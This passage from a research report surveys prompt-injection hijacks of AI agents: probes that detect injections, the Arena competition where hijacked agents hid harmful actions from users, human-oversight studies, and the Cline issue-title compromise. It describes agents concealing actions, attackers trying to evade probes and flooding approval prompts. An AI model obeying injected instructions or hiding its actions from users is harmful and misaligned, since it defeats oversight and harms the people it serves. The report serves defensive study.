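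The researchers also tried to find out what the probes were responding to. They turned 128 possible descriptions of the situation into two-option questions, put them to each model, and measured how well its answers matched the probe's scores and the true labels. For Qwen3-8B, the best-matching description was that a tool output contained a directive about how the model should respond. That could also be true of a website that asks a visitor to enter a code. For the three models most resistant to attacks, the best-matching descriptions were about injected instructions influencing the model's next response, which is closer to describing obedience. These correlations don't show that any of the things described drives the model's behavior.

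### New attacks and attackers who adapt

Exposure probes transfer well to attacks they weren't trained on. When Qin and colleagues trained the existence probe on one of six kinds of attack and tested it on the others, it separated attacks from clean text perfectly every time. TaskTracker also detected short injections in five other languages, though the signal was somewhat weaker than in English. These tests don't show whether probes that predict obedience transfer as well.

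Abdelnabi and colleagues tried two attacks on TaskTracker. One told the model to lie about the new instructions, and the other described them as steps toward the user's task. Neither made the activations look like those for clean text. The researchers suspect that a very long injection might work better, because some long jailbreaks in their tests produced a weaker signal.

Dong and colleagues used a language model to rewrite injections repeatedly and kept those that hijacked the agent. Their probes detected these with AUROCs of 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma-4-31B. They also added a sentence to the injection telling the model not to encode awareness of the injection in its internal states. This did not affect detection on Qwen3-8B but lowered the AUROC on Gemma to 0.956.

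The rewriting attack, though, selected injections for their effect on the agent, not for a low probe score. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their attacks optimized directly against the probe. An attacker who knows that the agent uses an open model could train a similar probe and search for injections that hijack the agent without raising the score. Until someone tests such an attack, the results show that probes are hard to evade by accident but leave open whether they can resist a determined attacker.

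### Access, retraining and cost

Most companies that build agents on another firm's model can't use probes, but model developers can, and some do. Dong and colleagues cite classifiers at OpenAI and Anthropic that use activations to detect requests about harmful topics. Gao and colleagues mention activation probes among the safeguards for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A classifier for harmful topics, like the content filters tested on ATBench, isn't designed to detect hijacks.

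Each model generally needs its own probe, because the most informative layer varies and the same number can mean different things in different models. Training a probe can take little data. Dong and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.909 on Qwen3-8B with only 256 examples. AttnLocate works to some extent on new models without retraining. After Gao and colleagues trained it on Qwen3-8B, its AUROC on other models was between 0.859 and 0.921. Abdelnabi and colleagues didn't test whether a probe still works after a developer fine-tunes the model, so an operator would have to check this after every update.

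Running a linear probe takes almost no compute if the activations are already available. TaskTracker adds two passes through the model, one of them short, but generates no text. BASIS uses the agent's existing pass and adds two weighted sums, though the software that runs the model has to expose the attention weights. These methods all take much less compute than using a second language model to check every step.

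A company without access to its agent's activations could run a small open model on the same text and read that model's activations instead. Dong and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the text of other models' runs and applied Qwen3-8B's probe. It detected exposure to injected instructions about as well as the other models' own probes did. But the small model's activations reflect only how it responds to the text, not whether the agent has decided to obey the instructions.

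## How often a hijack stays out of the agent's final answer

Goal checks, replays and probes all need access to more of the run than the final answer, which is usually all a user reads. The best evidence on how often a hijacked agent's answer looks fine comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public competition in which people tried to take over agents without the user noticing. Gray Swan, a security company, ran it with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers, and Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026.

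### What counted as a success

Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Each of the 41 scenarios started from a prepared conversation in which the agent was partway through a user's task. The participant wrote part of the outside content the agent was about to read, such as an email. The agent then took a single turn, which could include several tool calls, and wrote its answer.

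In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a particular harmful action and its answer gave no sign that anything was wrong. A program called the tool judge checked the action by comparing the agent's tool calls, commands or clicks with the target set for that scenario. A language model called the prompt judge scored the answer from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, with a threshold of 7 for each. The researchers based the threshold on experience with earlier competitions and didn't tune it on the new data.

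Concealment was always one criterion, and others covered whether the agent misled the user about what it had done. In one shopping scenario, the user wants to post a five-star review. The attacker wants the agent to post a one-star review and then tell the user that the five-star review went up.

In at most 34 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent also hid the action from the user. Of these, 32 used both judges and two used only the prompt judge. The other seven scenarios used only the tool judge, so an attack there counted even if the agent's final answer exposed it. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, incorrectly describes the concealment requirement as applying to all the scenarios.

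### Two rates inside one number

Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its answer then passed the prompt judge.

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 16% of attempts passed the tool judge, and the published rate for passing both judges is about 53%. That 53% can't be a share of all attempts, because an attempt can't pass both judges without passing the tool judge. It must be a share of the attempts in which the harmful action happened, and multiplying the two rates gives the reported result:

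$$0.16 \times 0.53 \approx 0.085$$

The table does the same for three Claude models. Their action rates are approximate because they are calculated by dividing the success rate by the share of answers that passed.

| Model | Harmful action, share of attempts | Answer passed, share of harmful actions | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 53% | 8.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 3.1% | 41.9% | 1.3% |
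| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 2.7% | 37.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 2.1% | 23.7% | 0.5% |

The headline success rate for attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro is 17 times the rate for Opus 4.5. Gemini took the harmful action only about eight times as often, and the rest of the gap comes from how often each model's final answer left out the hijack. Attacks on Haiku succeeded 2.6 times as often as attacks on Opus, but Haiku took the harmful action only about 1.5 times as often. If the harm is a payment to a stranger, the harmful-action rate in the first column is probably the more useful figure, because the money is lost whether or not the answer mentions the payment.

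A model that resists more injections can still hide a larger share of the ones it follows. Attacks succeeded less often overall against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite than against the older Nova 1 Premier, but after a harmful action, Nova 2 Lite's final answer was more likely to show no sign of the hijack (37.8% against 33.2%).

The Claude models also weren't tested under quite the same conditions. Haiku 4.5 ran with its reasoning mode on, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Opus and Sonnet ran with it off. The figure for Opus is also based on fairly few cases. Opus faced about 12,000 attempts, which works out to roughly 250 harmful actions, of which about 60 passed.

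Participants could try an attack and read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attempt for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. All the success rates above are percentages of attempts.

This also affects the 53% concealment rate. It isn't clear whether the tool judge checked attempts that nobody submitted. If it checked only submissions, 53% is too high, because participants had probably already discarded many answers that gave the attack away. The figure is too low if the judge checked every attempt, because some hidden hijacks were never submitted and so weren't counted as hidden.

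### What passing and failing look like

Under the scoring rules, the 53% figure does not mean that a user would have caught the other 47%.

In one coding scenario, the attacker wants the agent to run a destructive command. An agent that runs it but sounds slightly unsure fails the concealment criterion with a score of 4 to 6. A second criterion requires the agent to justify the command as legitimate maintenance, and an agent that runs the command and mentions it neutrally, without justifying it, scores only 2 or 3. Neither answer warns the user, and a busy user could easily accept both.

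The same rules also err in the other direction, giving the highest marks to an answer that openly mentions the command and presents it as a helpful step. A developer who knows the project might well ask why a bug fix needed a file system cleanup. So "concealed" here means that the answer contained no sign of an attack, though it may still have mentioned the action.

The prompt judge also had more information than a user who sees only the final answer. It received a description of the scenario, which revealed the attack's purpose, and it scored the tool calls in the agent's last turn along with the text. It didn't receive the injection and was instructed to ignore any reasoning. A user with only the answer and no hint of an attack would presumably miss some signs that the judge detected. No users took part in the competition, so its results can't show how many. Studies of people supervising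 agents measure that more directly.

### How far the concealment rate carries over

Every participant was trying to hide the attack, because they usually couldn't win a prize otherwise. An attacker who only wants a file deleted may not care what the agent says afterwards, and the 53% doesn't measure how often an agent would leave the attack out of its final answer without being pushed to.

Participants also had more information than most real attackers, since they saw the whole conversation before writing their attacks and knew the exact action they needed. The organizers also asked for the providers' own filters to be off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the success rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. The top 50 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity.

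The competition's single-turn format is probably its most important limit for long tasks. The injection always arrived at the end of the prepared conversation, and the agent answered within the same turn, so a hijack could not be delayed and no later step could reveal the damage. In a 50-step run, the agent might more easily leave one extra action out of its summary because it has so much else to report. It might also find the result of that action later and mention it. The competition provides no evidence about either possibility.

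Nobody read the logs as part of the test, so the results show what a reader of final answers would miss, but not what a reader of transcripts would miss. In the scenarios with a tool judge, a simple program found the harmful action in the logs. But that program was written to look for a specific call, and a real monitor wouldn't have that information.

### Earlier and later rounds

The Arena followed the Agent Red Teaming challenge of 2025, which Gray Swan also hosted. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports 60,000 policy violations, or about one for every 25 conversations, and participants successfully attacked every agent. Success rates by model ranged from 1.47% to 6.49%, according to Gray Swan. That challenge didn't require concealment, so it provides no earlier figure to compare with the 53%, and its models are now well out of date. But developers kept using its benchmark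 for some time, and VentureBeat lists it among the tests in Anthropic's May 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.8.

The Arena's data show some sign of progress. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models and on a newer one, Gemini 3 Pro. The attacks worked 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five more rounds of the Arena between early 2026 and August. It also gives results for 11 recent models, including the company's own Beam, on adapted versions of AgentDojo and AgentDyn. With no defense, three of the models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) completed the attacker's goal in at most 0.2% of cases.

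All of those attacks used one fixed template, though. Reflection AI also had Gray Swan run an automated attacker against Beam, with up to 200 attempts per scenario. Single attempts rarely worked, but the attacker could still find a working attack in most scenarios by trying repeatedly. This fits the argument in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that human attackers are especially useful for testing models that already resist known attacks.

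Reflection AI's benchmark tests record whether the attack worked and whether the user's task got done, but not what the agent told the user. So they can't show whether newer models are better at disclosing a hijack than Gemini 2.5 Pro or Opus 4.5 were.

### Hijacked agents that finish the job

Many users will check an agent's work in a cruder way than reading its answer closely. They'll see whether the task got done. One of the models that Reflection AI tested, Inkling 1T, shows how little this can reveal:

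| Benchmark | Attacker's goal completed | User's tasks completed, no attack | User's tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo version | 43.4% | 83.5% | 51.2% |
| AgentDyn version | 45.4% | 76.7% | 75.0% |

The attacks succeeded about equally often on the two benchmarks. They made the agent noticeably worse at its work on the AgentDojo version, but lowered task completion by less than two points on the AgentDyn version. An operator who tracked only finished tasks would have had no reason to suspect a problem in the AgentDyn case.

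The AgentDyn figures also give a minimum for how often a run achieved both the attacker's goal and the user's. If 45.4% of attacked runs achieved the first and 75.0% achieved the second, the two groups add up to 120.4%, so at least 20.4% of runs must have achieved both. That minimum is about 45% of the hijacked runs.

How much should a finished task reassure anyone, then? By Bayes' rule, it changes the odds of a hijack by the ratio of two completion rates:

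$$\frac{P(\text{hijacked} \mid \text{done})}{P(\text{not hijacked} \mid \text{done})} = \frac{P(\text{hijacked})}{P(\text{not hijacked})} \times \frac{P(\text{done} \mid \text{hijacked})}{P(\text{done} \mid \text{not hijacked})}$$

In the case most favorable to the user's check, hijacked runs of Inkling 1T complete only 45% of tasks and other runs complete 76.7%, a ratio of about 0.59. If one run in 10,000 is hijacked, the chance that a given run was hijacked is about one in 17,000 if it finished its task and about one in 4,200 if it didn't. Even the higher chance is far too low to justify an investigation, because agents fail at plenty of tasks with no attacker involved.

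The same formula applies to a clean-looking answer. If an unhijacked agent almost always gives an answer that would pass the Arena's prompt judge, a passing answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro cuts the odds of a hijack roughly in half, and one from Opus 4.5 cuts them by about three-quarters. This helps, but a user about to approve a large payment would want much stronger evidence.

**Attacks on shopping agents.** Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce StakeBench in *Who Pays the Price?*. It tests agents on a simulated shopping site and measures attack success separately from disruption of the user's task. They tested two browser agents, each with two models, in 3,168 attacked runs. The attack came through the site's content in 1,872 of these runs and altered the user's own request in the rest. Attacks through the site succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the agent and model.

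When those attacks targeted the user (for example, by causing an unwanted purchase or leaking personal details), about half succeeded, and about 19% of runs disrupted the user's task. Even if every disrupted run was a successful attack, more than 60% of the successful attacks left the task intact. Wang and colleagues call this "stealthy parasitism". Attacks that targeted sellers succeeded somewhat more often but disrupted 35% to 39% of tasks, so they would have been easier to notice.

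They also varied how close the attacker's goal was to the user's. The user always wanted to buy a certain kind of product:

| What the attacker wanted | BrowserUse: attack succeeded | BrowserUse: task disrupted | NanoBrowser: attack succeeded | NanoBrowser: task disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A purchase of the same kind of product | 70.8% | 12.5% | 79.2% | 8.3% |
| A purchase of another kind of product | 30.6% | 9.7% | 27.8% | 12.5% |
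| Something other than a purchase | 5.6% | 27.8% | 27.8% | 48.6% |

On both agents, the attacks closest to the user's request succeeded most often, and few of those runs disrupted the task. The attacks furthest from the request caused the most disruption, often without achieving anything for the attacker. A check on finished tasks would therefore mostly catch the less successful attacks. A language model judged success and disruption, but it agreed with human reviewers about 90% of the time on each.

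**Attacks on long browsing tasks.** *WebTrap* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent completes both the attacker's goal and the user's in the same run. This happened in 47.6% of runs with the paper's own attack, compared with 17.5% for the best of six existing attacks. On one set of long tasks, the paper's attack achieved its goal in 66.7% of runs. These figures can't be used to calculate what share of hijacked agents finished the user's task, because they have different denominators. The 66.7% is 16 runs out of 24, and no number of runs out of 24 gives 47.6%.

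In those 24 long runs, the agent completed the attacker's goal 16 times and the user's task 18 times, so it did both in at least 10 runs. Without an attack, it completed 23 of the 24 user tasks. The attack was much more visible on medium-length tasks, where the agent achieved the attacker's goal in 14 of 24 runs but finished only 10 of the user's tasks, down from 22 without an attack.

Liu and colleagues assume that the user sees only whether the task got done. They don't measure what the agent's answer reveals, so some of the agents that completed both the user's task and the injected one may have mentioned the injected one. Their measure therefore can't be added to the Arena's concealment rate or compared with it directly.

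A benchmark's measure of task completion is also stricter than a user's, because the program that grades a run can compare the result with the correct one. In the email run, such a program would mark the summary as a failure, while the user would consider the task finished. Hijacks that leave out or distort information can therefore count as failed tasks on a benchmark even when the user thinks the task succeeded.

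### Where in the run the injection sits

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the amount of work the agent has to do before it meets the injection affects the attack's success. They left the injected text in place and changed where the agent started. When BrowserUse started on the shop's home page and had to find the product itself, the attack succeeded in 70.8% of runs. When it started at the injected text, the attack succeeded in 97.2%.

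The researchers interpret the runs as showing that the agent got lost less often on the way to the injected text, not that it became more likely to follow the text once there. If it follows the text 97.2% of the time after reaching it, a rate of 70.8% for the whole task would mean that it reached the text in about 73% of runs. The attack success rate for a long task therefore partly measures how good the agent is at the task, and an agent can look secure because it often fails before reaching the injection.

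The earlier result from Wen and colleagues, that injections in the first round of tool use succeeded more often than later ones, concerns a different question. They compared injections that arrived at different points, while Wang and colleagues changed only the distance the agent had to cover. Neither result shows whether an early hijack is easier to hide than a late one.

Wang and colleagues conclude that their success rates for full tasks are a lower bound on the threat to a more capable agent, since it would reach the injected text more often. That assumes it would be just as easy to hijack once it reached the text, which is doubtful given the low rates for some recent models. But when an attack does work, a more capable agent is also more likely to finish the user's task afterwards, so a user who checks only for finished work would be even less likely to notice.

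## What human overseers notice

No users read the agents' answers in the Arena. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested what users notice by having 303 people work with agents that the researchers had compromised.

### The test with 303 people

Each participant did three of nine tasks, such as choosing a candidate from a set of CVs or replying to emails. The researchers built an attack into every task. Five attacks planted instructions in content the agent read. Hidden text in one CV, for example, inflated that candidate's qualifications. Three attacks worked through the agent's memory. In one of these, a poisoned developer guide led the agent to recommend a malicious software package. The last attack changed the description of a ride-booking tool so that the agent added $10 to a competitor's fare.

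Participants believed they were doing ordinary work. Some saw only a disclaimer at the start, while others saw a short warning next to every response. The rest had to acknowledge a dialog box that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious. Afterwards, participants answered a neutral question about whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output.

| Warning | Participants | Noticed something | Technical professionals | Everyone else |
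|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer at the start | 183 | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Reminder with every response | 60 | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 60 | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Only 2.7% of people correctly described the attack, compared with 17.2% of those who got interrupting alerts. The 2.7% figure seems to cover only the disclaimer group. Some attacks left visible traces, including one that made the agent write "Universität" instead of "University" in a cover letter. Only 6.3% of the disclaimer group noticed anything odd in that task.

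Before the test, 75.9% of participants said they often or always check an AI's output. These participants noticed attacks no more often than the others did.

Technical professionals noticed slightly less than everyone else under all three warnings. In the disclaimer group, none of them noticed anything wrong with the malicious software package, compared with 8.1% of the others. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox". They argue that experts use their knowledge to judge the quality of the agent's output and assume that the process behind it is sound.

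The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. A gap between 6.8% and 9.6% could easily be chance in groups of this size. Expertise clearly helped in a different experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Beginners found and fixed 17% of the defects that the automatic checks missed, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Those participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality, so they had a reason to inspect the code. Expertise may help mainly when people are looking for a problem.

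### Doubts about the figures

Li and colleagues counted an answer of "unsure" as noticing, which raises the reported rates. The study also had no uncompromised tasks, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. Someone who answered "unsure" every time would have had a perfect score. The alerts may therefore have made people better at spotting attacks, or just more willing to say that something might be wrong. The rise in correct descriptions, from 2.7% to 17.2%, is better evidence that the alerts helped.

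The questionnaire may also have raised the rates. On the published form for the cover-letter task, participants are asked whether anything seemed odd and, two questions later, learn that one letter contained manipulated content. If the other forms follow the same pattern, participants knew about one attack before they answered questions about the next.

The mismatch in group sizes is harder to explain. According to the design, 101 people were randomly assigned to the disclaimer, 103 to the reminder and 99 to the alert, but the results table lists 183, 60 and 60. If the larger disclaimer group wasn't formed at random, its members may have differed from the others in ways that affected the result. With the group sizes in the table, the difference between the disclaimer and the alert is statistically significant, but the difference between the reminder and the alert isn't.

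It's also unclear what the 8.6% is a percentage of. The paper describes it as a share of participants, but another of its tables lists 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, as having perceived an attack. The two figures are consistent if 8.6% is the share of attacks that people noticed, since each participant faced three. If so, a person's chance of noticing at least one attack over several tasks is higher than 8.6%.

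Participants saw a chat window and the task's materials, such as the CVs or a simulated inbox, but not a full log of the agent's actions, so the results apply to users rather than to analysts who review logs. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an old model that followed the attacks 98.9% of the time. A newer agent would probably resist more of them, but the study is about what people notice once an attack has worked. The choice of model matters more for how the agent words its answer, because some models in the Arena's results hid a hijack more often than others.

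### Why people miss things

Psychologists studied people who supervise machines long before AI agents existed. Three of their findings seem especially relevant here.

**Automation bias** is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that usually alerted them when something needed their attention. When the aid gave no alert for an event, these students caught it 59% of the time, while students without the aid caught 97% of the same events.

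People who supervise agents may similarly pay less attention to their surroundings. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) compared people using websites alone with people supervising an agent on the same sites, which contained manipulative designs such as hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised the agent. But they were also less likely to notice it, reporting no manipulation 66% of the time, compared with 59% when working alone. They had concentrated on the agent's chosen path and on following its plan and actions side by side. So supervision can improve the outcome even though the supervisor is less aware of what is on the page, but that helps little if the agent itself has been compromised.

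**Declining vigilance** is the loss of attention during long periods of monitoring. In 1948, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand that moved in steps and occasionally made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

The closest equivalent for agents comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Claude Code, its coding agent, asked them for permission before running commands. In each session, the company replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

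The drop probably reflects more than fatigue, since testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked through fastest. The testers also had less at stake than a developer working on real code. Anthropic published the study to support replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, but the study doesn't report how often testers blocked harmless commands. Still, it provides some of the first real data on reviewer fatigue. Two months earlier, *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) had to assume a fatigue curve for reviewers of agents' actions because its authors knew of no measured one.

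A visible failure can restore attention, though maybe not for long. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants found 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task just before had visibly failed its checks. When a correct task came in between, they found 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, and overall there was no difference in detection rates between defects that came before a visible failure and those that came after one.

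People miss rare targets more often than common ones, even when they are alert. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 with a task modeled on airport baggage screening, in which people searched cluttered images for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did, because they had learned to give up sooner.

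Searching an image differs from reading an agent's log, so the numbers won't carry over directly. But the earlier base-rate example assumed one hijack in 10,000 runs, a hundred times rarer than the rarest tools in that experiment. A reviewer could work for months without seeing a hijack. Studies like the one by Li and colleagues, in which every run is compromised, leave out the effect of this rarity and probably overstate how much people would notice in ordinary use.

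### Approval prompts

Many agents ask the user to approve an action before taking it. The user can then stop a hijack before it does damage, but people nearly always approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an acceptance rate of 93%, and the company's later article reports 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic points out that the same product's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, which suggests that they read the plans, though they may reject a plan just because they want a different one. The test with planted commands is more informative. After 50 requests, testers blocked about 5% of clearly dangerous commands, not much more than the 3% of all requests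 that ordinary users reject. By then, what a request contained seems to have had little effect on the testers' decisions.

People who don't write software have similar trouble. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved actions one at a time. Another first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

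The group with standing rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions than the group that approved every action individually. The published counts imply that about 60% of unwanted actions went through in the first group and about 40% in the second. Members of the group with standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most of the decisions themselves. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. No attacker was involved, and more than a third of the actions were unwanted, so these people had far more to find than someone watching for a rare hijack.

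Even an attentive user can't recognize a hijack if the permission prompt shows too little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that some products display only "Allow this action?", while most show the raw command on a single line. Technical users can judge a raw command, but many other people can't.

Even an expert can learn very little from reading some commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review was part of the problem in 105 of them. Of those, the user had turned on automatic approval in 80, and the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files in 31 (some cases had both problems). One user was asked to approve "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

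In the email run, asking the user for approval helps only if the request names the contract email. A request to run a tool called "modify_message" probably wouldn't protect them.

The agent's model often writes the description in the approval prompt, so a hijacked agent can attach a reassuring reason to a dangerous command. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to designing the software around an agent's model, recommends showing that software's own warning before the agent's description. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) ties each approval to the effects displayed in the prompt, so an agent can't get approval for one action and then carry out another. This protects only the displayed effects, and an attacker can still flood the user with requests. In tests with simulated users, flooding always worked when the number of prompts was unlimited, and worked 45% to 60% of the time when it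 was limited.

Refusing a request may not stop an agent from trying to do the same thing another way. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one person described refusing several requests, watching the agent try another approach, and being unable to tell whether it still respected the limit. A hijacked agent could do the same, so an overseer who refuses a request should probably also check what the agent has read.

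### Reading the log

There seems to be no controlled study in which people try to find hijacks in a mix of ordinary logs and logs from injected agents. The three security engineers in the StepShield study saw only rogue runs, none of which involved an injection.

The best substitute is *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three studies. In each, 12 employees of a large technology firm checked the work of a web-browsing agent. The agent made ordinary mistakes, and nobody attacked it.

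In the first study, participants watched the agent work and could read its log, which listed its steps with explanations and screenshots. One task was to compare the price of annual aquarium passes with that of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In another task, the agent wrote in its log that it had added three items to a shopping cart. The participant believed this, but the cart contained two. A hijacked agent's log could similarly mislead a reader who relies on the agent's description of its actions instead of the calls and results themselves.

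The last study compared this log with a redesigned one that listed the task's requirements, marked whether each was met, and showed the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps. Participants had about five minutes per task to judge whether the agent's answer was correct.

| | Ordinary log | Redesigned log |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
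| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the first two rows are calculated from the published averages. They show that the slight gain in overall accuracy, from 73% to 77%, came entirely from fewer false alarms. People caught the same number of wrong answers as before, but faster, and were more confident about the ones they missed. With 12 participants, the study could easily have failed to detect a modest improvement.

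These people caught only about half of the errors, even though they had been told to check the answer, had only a few minutes' worth of log to read, and faced a wrong answer every second time. Developers at work review logs less thoroughly. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who described spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full reviews.

Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's overall process looked reasonable. This suggests that overseers may also miss partial hijacks, where most of the steps do serve the user.

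### What helps

Interrupting alerts have the best evidence. In the study by Li and colleagues, they roughly tripled the rate at which people noticed attacks, while only 24% of people shown a disclaimer remembered seeing it. But every task in that study contained an attack, so an alert about suspicious output was never a false alarm. In real use, most alerts might be false, and people would probably learn to dismiss them, as they do with permission requests. People in the study who missed the attack despite an alert or reminder also often reported trusting the agent more afterwards, because they took the warnings as a sign of a well-designed system.

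How much an alert helps seems to depend on how easy the agent's work is to check. With alerts, the share of people who noticed a problem rose from 6.3% to 40% for the cover letter and from 9.8% to 50% for a web search with made-up citations. For the travel booking and the inbox, it reached only 15%, up from 7.9% and 9.3%. Li and colleagues explain that a letter is quick to check, while comparing fares or tracing what happened in an inbox takes real work. That seems right, but the alert group probably had only about 20 people per task, so the gap between 40% and 15% is five people.

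In the coding experiment, participants also spent longer on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the failures, so high confidence was not a reliable sign that they had fixed the defect. An alert that shows the user the evidence directly, such as the supplier's usual account number next to the new one, could save much of the time spent checking.

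**Summaries of deviations** have a weaker record. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people caught 65% of wrong answers with a list of requirements and assumptions, compared with 39% using a flowchart of the agent's steps. But the tasks differed between the two formats, and the advantage didn't hold up in the controlled study. The summaries also relied on the agent's own account, so if the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the summary did too. A summary based on a hijacked agent's account could therefore falsely reassure the user.

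A separate monitor could write the summary instead. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether monitors can find where an agent departed from a user's instructions without saying so, and point to evidence the user can check. It does not test whether people catch more departures with the monitors' help.

**Marking where each instruction came from** might work best against hijacks. If the prompt in the email run showed that the request to mark the contract email as read came from a marketing email, the user could reject it at a glance. Li and colleagues recommend showing people this kind of evidence, but they didn't test it, and nobody else seems to have tested it with people. The label can't come from the agent, because *Approve What, Exactly?* found that agents don't reliably report where a call originated. It would have to come from a separate tool such as AttnLocate, and the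 user would see that tool's mistakes presented as facts.

Practice with feedback may also help. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. Some of that gain may just come from getting used to the task. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends measuring how well human oversight works in practice. A company could measure this and give people practice by occasionally planting a harmless test command among the real requests, then telling them whether they caught it. The tests would also make the targets less rare.

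## Real hijacks and the monitoring in deployed products

Companies that sell agents run automated checks while the agents work, and incidents from 2025 and 2026 show the kinds of hijacks those checks need to catch. In the best-documented incident, people reconstructed the hijack from build logs and a public archive, and no monitor seems to have raised an alarm.

### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding agent. In December 2025, its maintainers set up a separate agent, running on Claude, to sort the issues (bug reports and requests) filed on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue, and the agent could run shell commands. Security researcher Adnan Khan showed in *Clinejection* (2026) that the setup pasted each issue's title directly into the agent's prompt.

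Someone exploited this on January 28, 2026, with an issue title that began with "Performance Issue", followed by instructions to install a helper tool and then continue sorting the issue. The tool's address appeared to belong to Cline's own repository, but the code came from the attacker's copy of it, and installing the tool would run the attacker's script.

The agent had no permission to publish software, but it shared a file cache with the job that builds Cline's nightly releases, according to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026). An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine files, then replace them with poisoned ones. The nightly job would load the poisoned files and expose the tokens Cline uses to publish its software.

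| Date (2026) | Days since the injection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| January 1 | −27 | Khan reports the flaw privately and gets no answer |
| January 28 | 0 | The attacker files the issue and changes its title about five minutes later |
| January 31 to February 3 | 3 to 6 | Nightly builds fail in an unusual way |
| February 9 | 12 | Khan publishes the flaw; Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes but deletes the wrong token |
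| February 17 | 20 | Someone uses the token that still works to publish an altered version of Cline |
| February 19 | 22 | Michael Bargury publishes the planted title |

Khan noticed the failed builds because he already knew about the flaw and kept checking Cline's logs. One cleanup step had failed without any output, which is typical of an attack tool he had written. He thought the issue-sorting agent was the most obvious way in but couldn't be sure. Bargury then found the original title in a public archive of GitHub activity (*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, 2026).

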